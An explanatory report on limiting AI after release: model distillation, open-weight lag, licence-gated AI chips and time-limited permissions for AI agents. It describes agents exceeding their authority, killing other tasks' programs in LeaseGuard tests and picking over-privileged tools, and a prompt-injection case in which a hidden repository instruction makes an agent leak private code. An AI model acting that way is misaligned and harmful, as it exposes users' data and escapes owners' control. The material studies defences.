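Even a customer with no access to the weights can copy part of what a model does. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a common and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it with Claude without permission.

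In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It said the activity involved more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

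The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own, and used the exchanges as training data. Moonshot allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Because Anthropic doesn't allow access from China, Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges from May to July.

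If these reports are accurate, closing an account had a limited effect, because the company could collect more answers through another account. Answers accumulate as partial copies of the weights do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says one of the distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, so answers from the kind of model that the US government had suspended in June may now be in someone's training data.

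The figures come from a company that competes with those it accuses, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the accounts. The US government supports the general allegation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since 2024. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously.

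It is harder to tell how much the distillation achieved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges shows the scale of the attempt, but not how much the resulting model improved. A distilled model also isn't a copy of the original, and its developer still needs a model to train and the computers to train it. But if the developer publishes the weights, as Alibaba and DeepSeek have done with many of their models, nobody can withdraw any capabilities the model acquired.

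### How long a capability stays scarce

Open-weight developers catch up even without distillation. Let L be the time by which open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and let a be the time since a closed model introduced some capability. If the developer withdraws the model at that point, the capability remains scarce for roughly

max(0, L − a)

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that November, put the lag at less than a year and said it had shortened over time. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model, which Lawfare quotes, says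 the model is about three to six months behind.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 when it was three days old. With a lag of seven months, withdrawing it permanently at that point would have kept its new capabilities scarce for nearly seven months. Withdrawing it after five months would have kept them scarce for about two more months, or not at all if the lag were three months.

The lag is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show when an open-weight model will match a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. The lag could also grow if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, or if they depend heavily on distillation and American companies prevent it. And people who can't afford the hardware to run a very large model gain little from downloading it. Still, a developer that withdraws a model should probably expect an open-weight model to match it within months rather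 than years. Those months can be valuable if other people use them well, for example to repair the flaws that the withdrawn model could have found.

### The case for access that nobody can end

Defenders of open weights can accept all of this and see the inability to withdraw a model as an advantage. No company can retire the model, raise its price or cut off a competitor's customers, and no government can switch it off. When Anthropic suspended Fable, a hospital or a small company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working.

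Scientists have another reason to want a copy. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models create problems for reliable research that extra information from providers generally doesn't solve. A researcher with the weights can examine the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, and can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Repeating an experiment on a hosted model depends on the provider keeping that model available.

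The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) also credits open weights with helping research, including safety research, and with making flaws easier to find. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, so most researchers could not examine one without published weights.

But people who want to misuse a model get the same guarantee. The November 2025 update found that users had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. A provider that discovers this on its own servers can close the account, but the developer of an open-weight model may not find out and could not stop it if it did.

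One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) do this by filtering the training data, which they argue makes safeguards more resistant to tampering. Filtering avoids a weakness of safeguards added by fine-tuning, which often leave the underlying capability in place for someone else to revive. However, the developer has to know in advance which knowledge will be dangerous.

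*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers release weights in tiers, based on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. The January 2025 report describes a broad consensus that a release should be judged by how much it adds to the risks from existing models and other technologies. By this standard, publishing a model no better than one already available for download adds little risk, even though nobody can reverse the release.

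The case for caution is much stronger for a model well ahead of every open one. A developer that is unsure about such a model can wait three months and then publish it, but it can't withdraw the model once others have copied the weights. Waiting keeps researchers and users from benefiting in the meantime, and the reason to wait gets weaker as other open-weight models catch up.

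## AI chips that stop without a renewed licence (2024 to 2026)

Nobody can recall copied weights, but whoever has them still needs suitable chips to run them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see this as a reason to regulate AI through its hardware. Data and algorithms spread easily, while AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until its owner loaded a new signed licence. The owner could get the licence by email and carry it to the chip, so the scheme would work even in a data centre with no network connection.

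In January 2024, two groups of researchers proposed AI chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed. Petrie (2024) then worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer could deploy quickly, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. A regulator is the grantor, the chip's owner is the holder, and the chip is the enforcement point.

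### What the licence contains and how the chip checks it

The licence is a small file with three items: the number of the chip it is for, the number of the licence itself, and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then works as follows:

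1. When it starts, it checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, and refuses to start otherwise.
2. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence. The signature must be genuine, the chip number must be its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, and the allowance must be sensible (not negative, for example).
3. If it finds no such licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
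4. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Petrie's example is a licence for 10^15 clock cycles. On a chip that runs at 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles a second, it lasts

10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

An owner can store several licences in advance so that the chip doesn't stop in the middle of a job. If each licence allows C cycles, the chip runs at f cycles a second, and k unused licences are in its memory when the regulator stops issuing new ones, the chip can run for at most

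(k + 1)C / f

With four spare licences of the example size, that period is 29 days. The regulator can't shorten it, because the chip has no way to receive a cancellation. Licences therefore expire but can't be revoked. When Petrie writes of revoking the use of chips, he means issuing no more licences.

Switching a chip off wastes the rest of its current licence. If an owner restarts a chip one day into a 5.8-day licence, the other 4.8 days are lost. Petrie accepts this because storing the remaining allowance would require secure memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't.

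### Counting work instead of time

A licence that expired on a set date would need a clock the owner couldn't change. Trach and colleagues showed that this is hard even on a running machine, because its operator can slow the clock or set it back. An offline chip would also have to keep time while the power was off.

Counting cycles avoids the problem. If the owner slows the chip from 2 gigahertz to 1, a licence for 10^15 cycles lasts 11.6 days instead of 5.8, but the chip does no more work in total.

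The disadvantage is that an unused licence never expires. An owner could store 50 licences, switch the chip off, and years later run it for 289 days, whatever the regulator had decided in the meantime. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. This limits how much work a chip can do after the regulator stops issuing licences, but the regulator won't know when the chip will do it.

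Clock cycles also measure how long a chip runs, not what it runs. Petrie chose them because the aim is only to switch chips on or off, every AI chip can count them, and a chip with several internal clocks can compare them to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, such as arithmetic operations, energy, and data sent to other chips. Metering that data would show that many chips were working together, but both training and running a large model can require this. They also suggest that an unlicensed chip could run more slowly instead of stopping.

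### Forged licences, old firmware and tampering

The signature prevents owners from writing their own licences, and the chip number prevents them from using one licence on multiple chips. To prevent reuse on the same chip, the chip has to store the numbers of used licences in memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. Signing this record isn't enough, because the owner could replace it with an older signed copy. LLD had to prevent the same attack on its lease records.

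Petrie prefers to record licences in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but nobody can repair. Chips already use such fuses to record firmware versions. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, which limits how many licences it can use in its lifetime. The table assumes one fuse per licence and a chip that runs continuously at 2 gigahertz for five years.

| Cycles per licence | Running time | Fuses needed for five years |
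|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 13.9 hours | 3,156 |
| 10^15 | 5.8 days | 316 |
| 10^16 | 58 days | 32 |

A chip with 100 spare fuses would use them up in about 19 months on licences of the example size, or sooner if its owner restarted it often. The regulator would probably have to issue longer licences, and would then wait longer for a chip to stop.

If a chip has no suitable memory, it can generate a request containing a new random number each time it starts. The regulator signs the request and returns it. An old reply won't work because the number has changed, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

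An owner might also try to replace the firmware with a version that doesn't check for licences. The chip rejects altered firmware because it lacks a valid signature from the manufacturer, but genuine firmware from before the licensing scheme has one. To block these older versions, the chip needs rollback protection, which records the oldest version it may run and only allows that minimum to increase. If a later release has a flaw, an owner who never installs the correction can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants manufacturers to test each release thoroughly, and chips to attest to the oldest version they will accept.

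Physical tampering is the hardest attack to prevent. Someone with physical access to the chip might interfere with the wires to the meter or disable the part that halts the chip. A chip can compare several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if their readings differ. It can also check the allowance during operations it must perform often. Tamper-evident packaging and surprise inspections would help catch owners who tamper with their chips.

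Petrie concedes that these measures don't make the firmware version fully secure, but he expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low. The risk of tampering also depends heavily on who owns the chips. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish companies that would be very unwilling to get caught from attackers, such as some governments, that would spend heavily and wouldn't care who found out. Surprise inspections don't work against a government that won't admit inspectors.

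### From the design to working products

Petrie estimated that developers could build a firmware proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the scheme could be in use within 12 months. A version built into the hardware would take two to four years and could use the same licences. He said the development time was hard to estimate without knowing the chips' internal design. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that its H100 chip already had signed firmware and rollback protection, but it did not state how much secure memory was free.

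Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent for part of the idea. Intel sells server processors with some features locked, and customers buy licences to unlock them. O'Gara and colleagues mention the product but describe research on licensing AI chips as still at an early stage.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that reports on its chips, has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, attestation also confirms that the hardware is genuine. The program only reads data, so it can help show where a chip is but doesn't stop the chip from working.

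In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that participation was still voluntary for most customers, and that Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from all of them. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia has not said what happens to customers that don't comply.

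### Who would sign the licences

Petrie does not say who the regulator should be, but argues against giving the role to chip manufacturers, which might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Manufacturers could still deliver licences that a regulator had signed. O'Gara and colleagues call this a policy question, and suggest that engineers could make it easier to answer by designing systems in which several parties issue licences together.

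Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of offline licensing, as part of a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt the training of dangerously powerful models anywhere in the world. A national regulator or a treaty body would give each chip a quota of arithmetic operations. Renewal might be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner came under new export controls, or if the general risk from AI had become too high. They warn that a developer could evade limits on individual chips by splitting a large training run into smaller tasks. Refusing renewal entirely would avoid this, since a chip without a licence can't do even a small task.

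Whoever signs the licences has to protect the signing key. A thief who got it could license any number of chips until the theft was noticed, and to some extent afterwards. The regulator could switch to a new key, but the old public key is in every chip's firmware, so each owner would have to install an update, which the thief's customers would have no reason to do. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, because anyone who has it can sign firmware that ignores licences. Petrie also considers the possibility that a manufacturer's employee plants a hidden weakness.

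One defence is to require signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of them. If m out of n regulators must sign, a thief needs m keys. But n − m + 1 regulators can then block every licence by refusing to sign:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |

Refusals matter because a regulator could abuse its power by withholding licences, either to put pressure on a foreign government during a trade dispute or to help a favoured company. Requiring every country in a treaty to sign would give the best protection against stolen keys, but it would also let any one country stop all the chips. Requiring something like six of nine signatures seems a better compromise, provided that the nine signers are independent enough not to act as a bloc.

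### The dispute over kill switches

The main argument for licensing chips is that it still works after other controls have failed. Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, and smugglers have found many ways around them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes shell companies that import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. With offline licensing, those chips would soon stop working unless the smugglers kept obtaining licences under false pretences. If an inspector found that chips were missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop licensing them without knowing where they had gone.

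The same argument applies to copied models. If every suitable chip needed a licence, a regulator could refuse licences to people running a stolen copy. But neither the licence nor the meter identifies the model, so the regulator would have to learn from another source which chips were running the copy, or stop licensing a great many chips at once.

Licensing could also benefit chipmakers. Petrie suggests that governments might let them sell to customers who would otherwise be off limits, because the chips would stop working if a customer broke the rules.

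Nvidia has opposed this kind of control. In August 2025, it said that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. It argued that a built-in way to disable hardware would damage trust in American technology and give hackers a weakness to exploit.

The argument about hackers is weaker against offline licensing than against a remotely operated switch. Petrie's chips don't respond to any command to stop, so a stolen licensing key is mainly useful for running chips that should have stopped. But a thief who could also load files onto somebody else's chip could give it a licence with the highest possible number, and the chip would then reject every genuine licence. A successful attack on the regulator's systems could also prevent renewals, and chips would begin to stop as their owners ran out of spare licences.

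Nvidia's point about trust is harder to answer. A hospital in Brazil or a telephone company in India that bought licensed chips would depend on a regulator, perhaps a foreign one, for as long as it used them. Whether the regulator sends a command to stop or withholds a licence makes little practical difference to the buyer. Some buyers would presumably choose chips from another country, even if they were slower. Shared control over the signing key would reduce this problem, but the United States would have to give up some of the power that makes the scheme attractive to it.

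### What the Chip Security Act requires

The US Congress has chosen to track chips instead of disabling them. As of 4 December 2026, its Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that leaders of both chambers then agreed to include it in the final bill with minimal changes. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century.

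The *Chip Security Act* has become less strict about technology since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the US Senate in May 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It also told the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included disabling them.

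The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from 28 June 2026, sets out the following duties and limits:

- Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.
- The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo.
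- It need not be part of the chip. The options include regular on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks over a network.
- The department may require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there are signs of tampering.
- The department must study possible improvements every year for several years, and may make them compulsory.
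- It may waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at an undue disadvantage and certain other conditions hold.
- The requirements don't apply to chips in the United States.

The June text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that confines a chip to one area, or physical hardware changes for location checks. This doesn't expressly forbid the department from requiring them, and leaves room for argument about whether it could do so under other powers. The text no longer includes the phrase about modifying illegally acquired chips, though the department can still study other ways to prevent unauthorised use.

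Eastland's summary of the version agreed in December is consistent with this. Exported chips would need location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

A location check over a network relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own private key. If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. However, an owner who extracts the private key can cheat by answering from another machine near the server.

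A diverted chip that fails such a check keeps working, but the government learns that it may have moved and can investigate the buyer or block further sales. A chip can also pass the check while someone in a prohibited country uses it remotely. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese companies that rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of buying chips, and a separate bill to give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals. Offline licensing could cover both diversion and remote use if the regulator refused to license a data centre with such customers, but the regulator would first have to identify them.

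### Chips already sold

The main advantage of Petrie's design is that a firmware update can add it to chips customers already own, but getting the owners to install the update is difficult. He suggests making it a legal requirement, or a condition of the warranty and of easy approval for future purchases. A large cloud company would probably comply, but someone with smuggled chips has no warranty to lose, and those chips will keep running the old firmware.

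New sales would reduce the share of chips without the licensing mechanism much faster than the number of them. Suppose a million chips lack the mechanism and manufacturers sell another million with it every year. After four years, only a fifth of all chips would lack it, but there would still be a million of them, minus those that had broken down.

How much old, unlicensed chips matter depends on what people want to do with them. O'Gara and colleagues say that developers typically train a leading model on a large number of chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s. A developer evading the licences would have to gather that many unlicensed chips in one place or connect several sites, and would find it hard to hide them. The computing power used in the largest training runs has also grown more than fourfold a year, so a fixed stock of old chips becomes less adequate each year for training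 the most advanced models.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold the 1-terabyte weights of a trillion-parameter model, which is roughly enough to run one copy, though serving many users would take more. Seven can hold the weights if they are compressed to half that size. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA would fit on two chips. Grunewald says that smugglers' shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The largest would provide a tenth of the chips for a 100,000-chip training run, or enough to run 769 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

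The work needed for a physical attack also depends on the number of chips. If a technician needed one day to disable the licensing mechanism on each chip, 100,000 chips would take 274 years of labour, while 13 would take less than two weeks. If Petrie is right that attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, that difficulty offers some protection against an unlicensed training run, but very little against somebody who already has the weights and wants to run a single copy.

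## Time-limited permissions for AI agents (2025 to 2026)

Leases on hosted models and AI chips control whether a model can run. A lease can instead control what an AI agent may do while it runs, such as read one code repository or write to one database. When such a lease ends, the model keeps all its capabilities, but the repository or database rejects its requests. The resource enforces the lease, as with fencing tokens, so the lease applies regardless of who owns the model or whether its weights have leaked, but it protects only resources that check for it.

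Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user logs in with an older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

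The extra permissions are dangerous because agents read text that strangers wrote. In one reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that allowed only reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a program that won't build, which requires write permission.

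### Why standing credentials suit agents badly

Companies have long given programs their own accounts, called service accounts, with credentials that a developer creates once and nobody reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents are worse than service accounts because they choose their actions while running, based on inputs the developer never saw, and can delegate to other agents. A program that backs up a database needs the same permissions every night, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need to investigate a slow website. It might start with the server logs, then need the database, then ask a second agent to test a repair.

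*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends issuing a permission only when a particular action requires it. The agent still has to identify itself when it asks for a permission, so it keeps a separate credential that proves which program it is but doesn't authorise any action.

Asking the user to approve every request is a weak safeguard because people rarely refuse. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable. Agents don't reliably limit themselves either. The paper also cites a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges in more than 30% of cases.

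*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that when an agent delegates part of a task, it should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. SHARP had a similar rule for tickets. For agents that work indefinitely, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates a long-lived delegation from the permission to act. The owner signs the delegation once. The delegation can't carry out any action itself, but the system uses it to issue a short-lived permission for each cycle of work.

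### Elastic least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed an elastic version for agents whose jobs keep changing. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, within limits set by its owner. The organisation's security staff also forbid certain combinations of permissions, regardless of what the owner allows.

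Each permission above the baseline is a lease. The longest term for a permission x is

l_max(x) = L / w(x)

Here L is a constant, and w(x) is the power of the permission, a score for how much it lets the agent change. The paper suggests a score of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's permissions. If L is 60 minutes, the limits are:

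| Permission | Power | Longest lease |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Write | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Administer | 9 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

An agent could get around these limits by requesting a new lease whenever one ended, so the design also has a budget. Each lease uses up units for every minute the agent holds it, even if the agent never uses it, and the budget refills slowly. The agent can see these rates before it chooses a tool, and can return a permission early to save units.

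The price rises as the agent approaches the ceiling. In the example, the ceiling forbids combining three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change or send something outside. If a session already has m of the three, the agent pays the basic price multiplied by

1 / (1 − m/3)

This is 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. Repeated requests also raise the price of later ones.

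When a lease expires, the component that issues credentials withdraws the permission, and the agent returns to its baseline. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions at once. Neither step requires the agent's cooperation.

### The proposal's worked example

Suppose the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. A user asks the agent to fix a program in a public repository. The session already includes untrusted input, because the agent's baseline lets it read issues that anyone can post. Reading the code therefore uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository would also let the agent send information outside, so reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

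The agent reads for six minutes and then requests permission to write. The total rate is now 14 units a minute, because this is its second request. It finishes six minutes later and returns both permissions, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

In a second task, the agent is summarising issues in another public repository when it reads a hidden instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. It starts requesting access to one private repository a minute. Four minutes later, it asks to open a pull request (a public proposal to change the code), which would let it publish what it has read. The system refuses because the session would then combine all three things that the ceiling keeps apart.

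The agent gets access to eight private repositories, but its budget doesn't cover a ninth. The owner receives its further requests as a single question about 22 private repositories, which should look odd during a summary of issues. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight, at least 42 minutes before the leases would have expired. When it tries again to open a pull request, the system still refuses, because the private code it read is still in its context, the text it is working from. The restriction on pull requests lasts until the system discards that context.

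The budget also limits how much an agent can hold over a longer period. Add up the power of all its extra permissions, minute by minute. Unless the owner approves more, the total over T minutes can't exceed

b + rT

where b is the budget at the start and r the refill rate. In the example, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, enough to read 15 repositories throughout. In a session where the price is tripled, the agent could afford at most five.

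### What elastic least privilege leaves open

Parkinson and colleagues have not tested their proposal on working agents. They generated the example with a short simulation, chose its numbers to make the behaviour visible, and warn readers not to treat it as an empirical result. They suggest testing whether agents would respond to the prices by comparing agents that get no information, an instruction to use few privileges, visible prices, or visible prices with an enforced budget.

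The limits would still apply to an agent that ignored the prices, as long as every credential it could use came through the issuer. The issuer must also be able to end access on time. One type of GitHub token that would suit the design lasts an hour, so a 20-minute lease needs either a way to cancel the token early or a program between the agent and GitHub that stops forwarding requests. If cancellation failed, the agent could keep writing for up to 40 minutes after its lease ended.

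Another weakness of the formula for the lease term is that it gives the longest lease to permission to read private code, because power measures what an agent can change, not how secret the information is. An agent may need only seconds to copy the code. The paper acknowledges that its budget limits exposure rather than harm, and recommends either forbidding actions whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

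### Ending a permission with its purpose

Setting a fixed term for a permission means guessing how long the job will take. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that instead ends a permission when the part of the task that required it is finished.

In his example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and pass the setting to a second file. At first, the agent can use only the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, Portico issues temporary references for reading and editing that file. Once the tests pass, Portico cancels the references. The agent may still have the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new grant, and claiming to need the file isn't enough to get one.

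Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended, while the other system allowed all ten. These results follow from the designs, so the more useful finding is that the agent completed the test tasks equally well whether or not its permissions were cancelled.

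The test program handled one request at a time. If requests overlapped, Portico could approve an action and then cancel the permission before the action took effect, but the action would still go through. Preventing this requires checking the permission again immediately before the action.

### Leases that protect work already under way

In September 2026, Junru Zhu and three colleagues presented *LeaseGuard*, which is unrelated to the 2025 design for replicated data of the same name. It uses leases to protect a lease's holder from other agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to start a web server, but another program is using the network port it needs. An agent with administrator rights can free the port by killing the other program. The operating system allows this, but the agent may have no authority to interrupt somebody else's work.

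Each protected resource has a lease that records the task using it, who or what is responsible for that task, when the lease expires, and how to check that the task is still working. Before an agent acts, a broker (here a program that applies fixed rules) identifies the resource and looks for a lease. If the task holding the lease is still working, the broker allows harmless actions and limits those that would slow the task down. It blocks destructive actions unless the agent has a one-time override for that resource. Where possible, it offers an alternative, such as another port or a temporary folder.

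The evaluation used 60 newly written scenarios, divided equally among five families of conflict:

- The agent overwrites something that another task depends on.
- It takes a lock or lease that another task holds.
- It uses a name that is already taken.
- It exhausts a shared quota.
- It takes so much shared capacity that another task slows down.

Each scenario also had a version without a conflict. The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and Granite 3.3 with 2 billion. The table combines both models' results from the versions with a conflict.

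| Arrangement | Displaced the other task without authority | Completed the requested task | Completed it and left the other task intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to preserve other tasks | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| List of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| One action at a time on each resource | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Leases and a broker | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

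Telling the models to be careful helped only a little. Allowing only one action at a time made no difference, because an agent that waits its turn can still kill the other program. The list of forbidden operations protected other tasks, but it also blocked most of the work. The broker offered alternatives in 81 cases, and the agent completed its task in 73 of them. The broker's own decisions took less than a tenth of a millisecond on average, but asking the model to choose an alternative could add several seconds.

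A broker that blocks destructive actions should have a displacement rate of zero, so the high completion rate is more informative. The completion rate comes from artificial scenarios in which very small models chose from a fixed list of actions. A stronger agent that can write its own commands might find a way around the broker.

The paper states that its protection depends on every action passing through the broker. An agent with direct access to an administrator's command line can bypass the broker, and in 2026 agents reached systems outside their tests. The broker must also correctly identify the task behind each request. An early version accepted a forged task number, which let an agent displace the real holder. The researchers fixed this by also checking who was responsible for the task.

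A missed renewal is harder to handle. If a healthy task fails to renew its lease in time, the broker treats the resource as free and lets another agent destroy the task's work. When a lease controls access, expiry protects the grantor if communication fails, but here it puts an honest holder's work at risk. Longer terms would help, and they wouldn't have to keep resources locked after a crash, because the broker can reclaim a resource from a task that fails its health check. The researchers also suggest checking the task's health before treating an expired lease as abandoned.

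### Why cancelling the first credential isn't enough

Suppose a manager authorises an agent to arrange a business trip. The agent asks a second agent to find a hotel and gives it a token derived from its own. The first agent also queues a job to buy a train ticket that night and sends a booking request to an airline. The manager then cancels the trip. The first agent confirms the cancellation and stops, and the login server revokes its token.

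*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how delegated tokens, queued jobs and calls already in progress can all outlast the credential that started them. For example, if a user revokes an agent's permission while it is booking a flight, a second agent's token may still work, and a queued job may still buy the ticket. The airline may also complete the booking because it checked the agent's permission when it received the request. Two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent Protocol, let a user request cancellation but don't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped.

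Stopping everything the first agent started could also be wrong, since the second agent might be arranging hotels for another department at the same time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that revokes one link in a network of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid, independent chain of permissions leads to it.

Zhu and Wang add a rule that a job already started under the withdrawn authority can continue only if the system explicitly transfers it to another valid authority that is sufficient for the same job. The second agent can keep working for the other department, but it can't use that department's permission to finish the cancelled booking unless the permission covers that booking too.

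### Reaching quiescence

The aim is quiescence, meaning that nothing started under the old authority can still act. Zhu and Wang require a quiescent service to refuse every new action that relies on the withdrawn authority, and they require a record of each relevant action the service accepted before it began refusing. Agents may keep running if they have permission from someone else.

The protocol reaches this state in five steps:

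1. A central record gives the manager's authority a version number. To withdraw the authority, the system permanently retires that version, so nobody can use it to issue or delegate further permissions. Zhu and Wang call this the cut.
2. Each service that can carry out an action installs a fence, a rule that rejects requests made under the retired version.
3. Each service lists the tokens, jobs, timers and reservations that depend on the old authority. Every item must end, lose its ability to act, or move to another valid authority. Actions accepted before the fence get a receipt.
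4. The system matches every message sent between services with a record of what happened to it. Otherwise, two services could each report that they had no work left while a request was travelling between them.
5. A separate verifier examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

If a service doesn't answer, the verdict is indeterminate unless there is already proof of unfinished work. The protocol never treats a missing answer as a success, however long it waits, so it doesn't fail open.

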